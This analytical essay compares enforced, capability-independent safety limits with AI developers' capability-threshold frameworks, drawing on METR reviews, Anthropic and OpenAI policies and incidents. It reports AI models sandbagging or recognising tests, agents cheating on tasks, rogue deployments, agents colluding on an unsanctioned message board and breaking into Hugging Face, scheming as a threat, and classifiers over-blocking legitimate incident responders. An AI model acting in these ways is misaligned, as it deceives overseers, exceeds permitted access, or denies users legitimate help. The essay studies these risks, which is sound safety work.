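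Ammann would also like to prove that particular viruses can't enter human cells, which would mean modelling how their proteins interact with those on the cell's surface. She accepts that the wider defence system she has in mind is beyond current abilities. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

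The replies are weakest where an AI could cause harm by influencing people. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI won't exploit it. Ammann had already conceded that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because language is too open-ended, and recommended it for jobs such as balancing an electrical grid.

She also limits it to systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles. This limit is an estimate of model capability, and it is needed because a system that discovers a physical effect missing from the world model could use that effect to cause harm while obeying every rule in the proof. The water plant's wiring could also have physical effects that the model leaves out, though an opponent limited to 16 patterns on four wires would have very little to work with.

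Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann shares this concern. In *Safeguarded AI*, her thesis for the British programme, she writes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system they are using. Inspections can provide that reason, but someone has to keep doing them.

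### What the British programme has shown

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body, has backed the idea with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, by using AI in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The University of Oxford reported in April 2025 that nine teams would work on such guarantees (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

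The plan has since changed a great deal. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved the money to verification tools. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. He hoped that a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems would be the first demonstration that the tools work.

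ARIA later dropped its planned second phase, on applications to physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. One aim of the projects is to contain AI agents. Ammann also acknowledges in the thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

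ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason for the change, so the decision doesn't prove Dickson right about physical systems. But the programme has postponed the test of his claim. The strongest practical evidence Ammann cites is about software. In an earlier American programme, verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

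ARIA has funded theory, tools and early studies of physical applications, including mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, but has not reported a deployed system with a quantitative safety guarantee. According to the thesis, how much AI can speed up the work "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". The thesis lists water and wastewater operations among possible future applications.

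## Capability-threshold frameworks and how they fail

The companies that build the most capable models mainly sell general-purpose assistants, and any premise list for one would be longer than the water plant's. Their safety policies instead rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. The developer picks a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If the model falls below the threshold, the developer infers that ordinary safeguards are enough.

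The inference for a model that falls short is an inability argument. Write c for the model's real capability, s for its test score and τ for the threshold, all on one scale. Testers want to know whether c < τ, but they can only observe s, so they need a margin m for which

c ≤ s + m.

If the test score s plus a margin m is below the threshold τ, then the model's actual capability c is too. The test gives s but not m, which has to cover any ability the test failed to bring out or the model gains later.

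### A cyber inability argument, premise by premise

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. It starts from a list of risk models, which describe who might use the AI system to do what damage. For example, a criminal with little technical skill might use it to shut down a hospital's network. The developer has to claim that the list includes every route to an unacceptable harm, because the rest of the argument covers only the listed risks.

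The developer then derives proxy tasks from each risk model, such as breaking into a practice network that resembles the hospital's. A proxy that is too easy only causes false alarms, but a dangerous AI model can fail a proxy that is hard in a way the real task is not. For example, the test might require the model to work alone, while a real criminal could step in whenever it got stuck.

The next factor is the evaluation settings, meaning the tools, time and number of attempts the model gets. Suppose the model fails all 30 attempts at a task. A model with a true success rate of 9.5% would do the same one time in 20, so the testers can't rule out that rate at the usual 95% confidence level. If attempts are independent, an attacker with that success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 tries. The testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row to lower the upper limit on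 the success rate to one in a thousand.

The last step is to compare the results with the threshold and leave a margin. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't make such predictions with confidence. It had relied on observations and rough forecasts instead, and thought that doing so posed minimal risk at the time.

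Leading developers can no longer make much use of this argument for cyberattacks, because their models are too good at them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Vetted organisations get Mythos, while the public gets Fable, which has classifiers that also block some harmless requests. Anthropic's case for Fable therefore depends on its safeguards, and the replacement test showed that a classifier can't support a claim about every model.

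### Frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also requires them during development.

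Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* applies them to weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and also covers models that might undermine human control. Testers set an alert threshold below each level so that they are warned before a model reaches it. The gap between the two is the margin m in practice, and its size depends on a forecast of how much models will improve before the next round of tests.

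Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had the simplest structure. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply the next AI Safety Level, a fixed set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

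Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, rewrote the policy and dropped that general promise. Anthropic then revised it four more times, and the fourth revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. The revisions clarified one threshold, changed another, and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, request outside reviews. Version 3.1 also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company has that freedom, and it is much weaker than a duty to pause.

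### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic attributed the rewrite mainly to a measurement problem. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, models came close to thresholds and nobody could tell whether they had crossed them.

Biology was the worst case. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model can pass a written test without being much help in a laboratory, so the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies end. Anthropic calls this range of uncertain results a "zone of ambiguity".

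Anthropic also gave two reasons unrelated to tests: governments had become less interested in AI safety, and the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

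The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic sets goals in a public roadmap and will grade itself on them, but doesn't treat them as binding. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report that gives an overall level of risk based on capabilities, possible harms and safeguards together.

Anthropic is right that a yes-or-no test works badly when the answer is "probably not, but we can't be sure". Still, an outsider could check whether the company had kept an if-then promise, whereas a judgement that the overall risk is low is much harder to check. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", and eighteen days later it released Fable 5.1. That may well have been reasonable, but there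 is no rule agreed in advance for how to respond to such a change.

The new format also relies on a capability estimate. The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) opens with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. This is an inability argument, and according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

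### What state laws require

California and New York have made some of this compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds and assesses whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

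New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Both laws let the developer set its own threshold, so it can comply with one that its models will not reach for years. Neither gives the public a way to find out whether the developer's tests were any good. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

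### Tests that run out of difficulty

A test can show that a model can't do something only if the model fails part of the test. If every student in a class scores 100%, the teacher knows they can do at least that much, but not how much more they could do.

METR measures software ability by a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes about half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gave the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval was so wide because the model had nearly exhausted the set of tasks. An inability argument has to use the upper end of the interval, which here is five and a half times the central estimate.

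By June, METR (2026) could not set even an upper bound on the capability of Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of its hardest software tasks, which it had chosen to give one quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on background trends and information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time and tests.

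METR (2026) assessed the next model, Mythos 5.1, mainly from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and ran only a few tests of its own. This was a sensible way to use ten working days, but it makes the outside check depend heavily on the company it is supposed to check. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's own best task-based tests for automated research have also saturated.

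Testers can respond by writing harder tests. In November Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

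An inability argument can still be based on tasks that the best models do badly, but those tasks must be relevant to the risk in question. A model's failure to design a good evaluation is relevant to whether it can take over AI research, but is very weak evidence about whether it can break into a hospital's network, a kind of task where success is easy to verify and models have improved fastest. METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

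### Scores that understate a model

Even a hard enough test gives too low a score if the testers don't elicit the model's best performance. Elicitation can involve better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. The company thought the results were unlikely to be far off, and began to track such gaps.

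Elicitation also continues after release, when millions of users try things that the testers didn't. The usual reply is to add a margin, which works if somebody can say how large it should be, for instance by measuring how much earlier models gained from better tools in the year after their release. But past gains are only a guide to future ones. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August report that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and a margin based on past models would not account for a sudden change.

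A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately underperform. Its score is then too low, and better prompts may not correct it. Anthropic acknowledges, among the same limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This is a particular problem for the claim about covert capabilities, because a model that is good at hiding things could also hide that ability.

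A partial reply is that current models seem to need written reasoning for hard problems, so a model that deliberately failed a difficult test would probably leave signs in its text. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect that monitoring the reasoning of the most advanced models would work. But this reply is itself an inability argument, and it will stop working if models learn to solve hard problems without writing anything down. The report also describes runs in which agents cheated on METR's tasks, which inflates scores.

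METR's reviews depend on capability in the same way. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. This was an unusually clear limit on risk for an outside group to set, but METR expected it to weaken within months as capabilities improved.

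In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its July models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had dealt with the problem. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the low rating will be accurate only as long as the models stay limited, and Anthropic might not notice when it stops being accurate.

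### Had Anthropic's models crossed the research threshold?

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, even for people with the company's internal data. One example is Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 wording in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches this threshold when two conditions hold. Overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from extra computing power.

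In version 3.0, the wording about doubling the rate of progress could also have meant doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. The two are far apart, as a simple calculation shows. Let better algorithms add a to the yearly rate of progress and let extra computing power add k. To double the total while k stays the same, algorithmic progress has to rise from a to 2a + k, which is a factor of

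2 + k/a.

If algorithms and computing power contribute equally, the factor is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, and assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same, labour then has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. On these rough assumptions, a company could triple its researchers' productivity and still be well below the threshold.

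Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a true figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

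METR later made its own estimate with much more internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the result as about twice the earlier rate of progress, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. The choice of index also matters. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was only about a month ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

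METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Around the same time, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thought the same evidence showed that the company had already met it.

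These readings are closer than they sound, because they differ only on whether a number near 2 is slightly above or below it. The danger doesn't change abruptly at 2.0. A threshold is still useful as a reason to start preparing, but Anthropic didn't need to know whether the figure was 1.97 or 2.03 to do that. It could have started at 1.5, as a policy with a margin would have required.

The review also came late. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after that cutoff. In the meantime, METR had published assessments of two newer Anthropic models, and it published an assessment of a third four days after the review.

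When studies are slow, developers can apply the stronger safeguards before they are sure they are needed, which Anthropic calls a precautionary approach. In September 2026 the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon but couldn't replace the rare experts needed for a new one. The public version kept the previous model's biological safeguards.

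Precaution works well when the safeguards are affordable. If a developer always applies them, it doesn't matter which side of the threshold a model is on, so that part of the argument needs no capability estimate. The developer still has to show that the safeguards work against the model and its users. Precaution is harder to justify when the next safeguard is very expensive or, like security against the most capable states, doesn't exist yet. Then the only precautionary step left is to hold back the model.

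### Changing a threshold as a model approaches it

In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz points out that the new wording covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise, and leaves out other ways it might help. A little over three months later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the new threshold. There is no evidence that the model would have met the old definition, or that Anthropic changed the wording for that reason. But outsiders can't easily rule out either possibility, and the original purpose of if-then commitments was to avoid having to trust a company on such questions.

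Mowshowitz now expects AI companies to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed one even if it technically hasn't. If he is right, companies decide mostly by judgement, and the threshold mainly serves to prompt discussion.

Some revision is necessary, because people wrote the early thresholds before anyone had seen the abilities in question. Mowshowitz concedes that a company that can never loosen a rule will only adopt lax ones, but he complains that the bar for changing a rule is too low, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes and publishes marked-up versions of most of them, so critics can at least see what changed. A company could also apply each new definition only to models whose testing hasn't started, so that nobody could choose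 the definition after seeing the results.

### When the matching safeguards are missing

A developer can measure a model's capabilities correctly, choose the right safeguards and still fail to switch them on. Anthropic has run classifiers since May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers didn't cover traffic from Anthropic's contractors until April 2026. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap, and then judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher than it had previously assessed.

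Anthropic had treated its models as dangerous enough to need the classifiers, but a route around them stayed open, so the capability estimate wasn't the problem here. A capability-independent claim can fail the same way, as it did in the test environments that were supposed to be offline. The remedy in both cases is to check every path to the model regularly and record the date of each check.

### What outside reviewers can check

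Companies often respond to doubts about their thresholds by inviting outside review, which has changed at least one conclusion. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

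How much a review can establish depends on its terms. METR (2026) had ten working days to review Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off. METR stated that it wasn't trying to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold. A reader who sees "evaluated by METR" in a list of safety measures could easily miss this limit.

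The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and it redacted nothing. The November assessors had far more access, including data on training runs and interviews with staff. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one.

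The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement instead of the company's. That is an improvement because METR doesn't sell the models, but it doesn't make the measurements more precise. METR's own interval for the acceleration ran from 1.3 to 3. A reviewer who inspects a cable or a payment cap can give a more definite answer in an afternoon.

### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each one. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

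Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on those two words, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

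A perplexity threshold would avoid some of the problems with task-based thresholds. Perplexity takes hours to measure instead of months, needs no graders, and saturates more slowly than a list of 38 tasks. Testers can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns, without eliciting the model's best performance on a long task. A shared number would also make it harder for one company to change its threshold quietly.

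Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures for the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

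That last objection is the most serious, because a limit on perplexity can lead companies to improve their models in ways that perplexity doesn't capture. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, and it can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Companies could all stop at the agreed perplexity and then train their models to carry out cyberattacks, with hardly any change in perplexity.

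## The two approaches on the same cases

However companies measure capability, a capability threshold applies to a model, while a payment cap or a one-way link applies to a particular deployment of a model. The two kinds of safety argument therefore fail in different situations.

### A jump in ability between releases

Suppose the vendor of the payments agent replaces its model with one that is unexpectedly good at finding flaws in software. If the company's safety argument relied on the old model's inability to plan a theft, the argument may be false from the day of the switch, and nobody at the company would notice.

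Developers guard against this by testing on a schedule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timetables for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, along with promises not to underestimate what a model can do. If a model's capability jumps between two tests, the developer may learn of it from an accident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the company might already have crossed its own red lines.

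On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, another model it was developing, might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, so the company had to tighten safeguards on work already under way. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold eleven days later.

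The $8,000 limit on the payments agent's losses stays the same when the model changes, provided no premise in the argument for it contains a hidden capability estimate. Any premise that contains one needs a review at every release. If the limit failed, the bank statement would show a loss above $8,000.

### A narrow industrial agent

Enforced limits work best for an agent like the one at the water plant, whose only output is one of 16 chlorine levels. An engineer can calculate the worst result, and a daily water sample would reveal a faulty controller.

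A capability threshold has little bearing on the plant. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so poisoning a town of 900 people would fall below it. No model, however capable, can poison the town through the four wires, but even one below every threshold could do so if nothing limited the pump.

### Many copies acting at once

Developers often test one copy of a model at a time. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past some barrier. The developer has a 90% chance of seeing no successes in 100 test runs. But if 1,200 copies try independently, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, and that copy can send its method to the others.

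Something similar happened during the July incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, running in separate sandboxes, shared an unsanctioned message board.

A capability-independent claim can cover collusion between copies of a model if σ stands for the outputs of all the copies together, in any order, because collusion is then one of the possible sequences. The limit has to apply to the whole group, as when 200 payments agents share one spending counter. If the safety case instead assumes that the copies can't communicate, someone has to verify that separately.

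A large group of agents can also do a lot in the time it takes to stop them. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. In 35 seconds, 10,000 agents do about 97 hours of work in total, so the group needs a limit on its actions as well as an off switch.

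### A research agent with wide access

Before OpenAI releases a model, its employees use it in their work. At this stage the model can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk.

With enforced limits, the company can still prevent every agent from deleting the off-site backups, exceeding a computing budget or editing the software that shuts it down. But it can't cap the total harm, because the agents write code that will run with broad rights, as in the coding-agent example, and some of that code may train the next model.

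A threshold argument would justify this access by claiming that the model can't do serious harm unnoticed. METR's reviews suggest this claim is getting weaker. The company would quickly notice a deleted backup, but a subtle flaw in a training program might stay hidden for months, whichever argument the company had relied on.

### A chatbot asked for help with a weapon

Suppose a public chatbot has no tools and can only show text to the person who asked. If a user asks how to make a biological weapon, a monitor that checks actions would allow an answer, because showing text is permitted. Any harm would happen later, in a laboratory the company doesn't know about.

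In the replacement test, the opponent writes the most useful instructions that fit in an answer. H is then the worst that a reader could do with them, which no company could accept. A rate limit doesn't help much, because one answer may be enough, and isolation doesn't help because the answer has to reach the reader. If reviewers had to approve every answer and each reviewer could read 500 a day, a service that gives ten million answers a day would need 20,000 reviewers, most of whom couldn't tell working instructions from useless ones.

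Keeping knowledge from the model works for a random password, but weapon instructions depend on facts about nature. Even if a developer leaves the relevant papers out of the training data, a capable enough model might work out the missing steps from the rest of biology and chemistry.

The company can restore a ceiling by restricting the output to a form that people can check. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot might pick one of 200 leaflets instead of writing its own answers. Pharmacists can read all 200 and work out the worst that could happen if a customer got the wrong one, such as a parent giving a small child an adult dose. That worst case sets H for every model, as long as customers take the leaflets at face value.

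An opponent could also use the choice of leaflet as a code. Each choice carries at most log₂ 200 bits, or about 7.6. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so sending 5,000 letters to somebody who knew the code would take more than 650 answers. With a cap of 20 answers a day per customer, sending them all to one customer would take over a month.

A program can also easily check that a number is within a range or that a passage matches text in an approved library word for word. But people use chatbots largely to get answers that nobody prepared in advance.

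Even a good program cannot reliably check free text for harm if it sees only the text, because the same explanation of an attack can help one reader repair a network and another break into it. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked them. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

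A developer can instead check who reads the answers. OpenAI offers stronger abilities to vetted security experts through a programme called Daybreak, and has a similar arrangement for Rosalind, its life sciences model. The claim that no answer reaches anyone outside the approved list can hold for every model, because it is about accounts and log-ins. The claim doesn't cover what an approved reader does with the answer, or whether the model could mislead an honest scientist.

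For a chatbot that anyone can use, the developer ends up estimating capability. If the model is below the threshold, the developer argues that it gives a novice too little help to matter. If it is above, the developer relies on classifiers and later investigations, such as OpenAI's searches for signs of misuse across several accounts. These safeguards may greatly reduce the risk, but how much they miss depends on the model and its users. A failure might be discovered only when the police catch somebody, and even then it may be unclear how much the chatbot contributed.

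The same problem affects investment reports, legal advice and any other output that causes harm when a reader acts on it. Sometimes an organisation can limit what the reader is able to do. If a finance manager acts on an agent's report but can't pay out more than $50,000, that cap also limits the payments that bad advice can cause. A DNA synthesis machine that makes only approved sequences works the same way, but the machine's owner has to install that limit, not the company that runs the chatbot.

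### Stolen and openly released weights

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitor, rate limits, approval gates and classifiers. Before a theft, the developer can try to show that the weights can't be copied out, for instance because the only outgoing link is too slow. After a theft, H is the worst that anyone can do with the model, which the developer can't estimate without estimating the model's capability.

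It is hardest to show that the file can't leave when the thieves are the most capable ones. GovAI notes that Anthropic now presents Security Level 4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. The developer may also never learn of a theft, since a thief has no reason to announce it.

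When a developer publishes a model's weights, the upload is the commit point because it can't be undone. A gate can guarantee that nobody publishes the weights without three signatures, but the signers still need to know what the model can do to decide whether to sign.

They also need a much larger margin than for a model that stays on the developer's computers. Suppose better tools and further training add g to what people can get out of a model each year. If the developer tests its own service annually and can withdraw it, a margin of g is enough. For published weights, the margin has to be

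m = gT,

where T is the number of years that people go on using the file. The developer can't cap T, because it can't recall the copies.

Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, reports that the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's results in finding software flaws by using a smaller, cheaper model with more sophisticated software around it. A test of the small model alone would have understated what people could do with it.

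Schneier, a security expert, draws a much broader conclusion from the release of Kimi K3, a free model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that performs about as well as its American competitors. He argues that American companies are ahead by a few months at most, and that restricted access, export controls, kill switches and pauses are therefore all futile.

The developer's limits disappear when somebody downloads the weights, though even a few months before that may give defenders time to repair their software. Limits that other people enforce still work. A bank that refuses payments above $500 refuses them from a stolen model too, and the water plant's controller still allows a downloaded model at most 16 choices. Potential victims can therefore still make claims about their own systems that don't depend on the model's capability, but each has to build the limit, and most haven't.

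Developers who want to publish weights can also argue that the release adds little risk because an equally capable model is already public. This claim is easier to check, since developers can run the same tests on both models, but it still relies on a capability estimate. Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one over a long series of releases.

### What each approach costs

Engineers have to build an enforced limit once for each place where people use a model, while testers have to start again with each new model. Suppose an engineer needs 60 days to build and check the controller at one plant, and 20 days to test a new model for the same job. After three releases, both approaches have taken 60 days, and from then on the controller saves time. A vendor with one model and a million business customers can't spend 60 days on each customer, which helps explain why AI developers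 prefer thresholds.

Enforced limits also make agents less useful, as the benchmark results for default-deny authorization showed. Testing doesn't restrict the agent while the model stays below the threshold. Once the model crosses it, the extra safeguards can hinder legitimate users, as they did at Hugging Face.

Adding limits to a system that is already running is especially expensive. OpenAI says that securing its research environments after July caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring, a separate safeguard, uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

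Tests can cause delays too, since a developer that waits months for a laboratory trial may fall behind its competitors.

### Will companies make high-assurance cases?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, argued in early 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases for the systems that most need them. By high assurance he means something like a total existential risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. The systems he has in mind would outperform top human experts at virtually all work that people can do remotely. If companies build such systems within four years, he puts their chance of making an adequate case below 20%.

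One of his reasons is that the weights would have to be secure against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He doubts that any company can achieve this in time, especially without severely hampering its own work.

His other main reason is scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. Even if the evidence were very favourable, he might put the chance of scheming at 3%. The developer would then need another argument to reduce the risk about twelvefold. He thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that control measures can't reduce it even tenfold at a cost a company could bear.

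Earlier AI systems could help with the research. Greenblatt's optimistic estimate is that they might add the equivalent of six years of work, but five of those years would come from systems that need safety cases of their own.

He also expects companies to go ahead without such a case, because they would no longer be among the leading developers after a pause of many years. He wouldn't want a company to pause if it was notably more responsible than its rivals, since it could use its models to reduce the risks the others create.

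Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause fits this prediction. The person who led the rewrite defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and denies that a recent loss of hope for regulation prompted it.

OpenAI has moved somewhat in the other direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. This is progress, but we would also expect an aspiration and a two-week pause given Greenblatt's argument.

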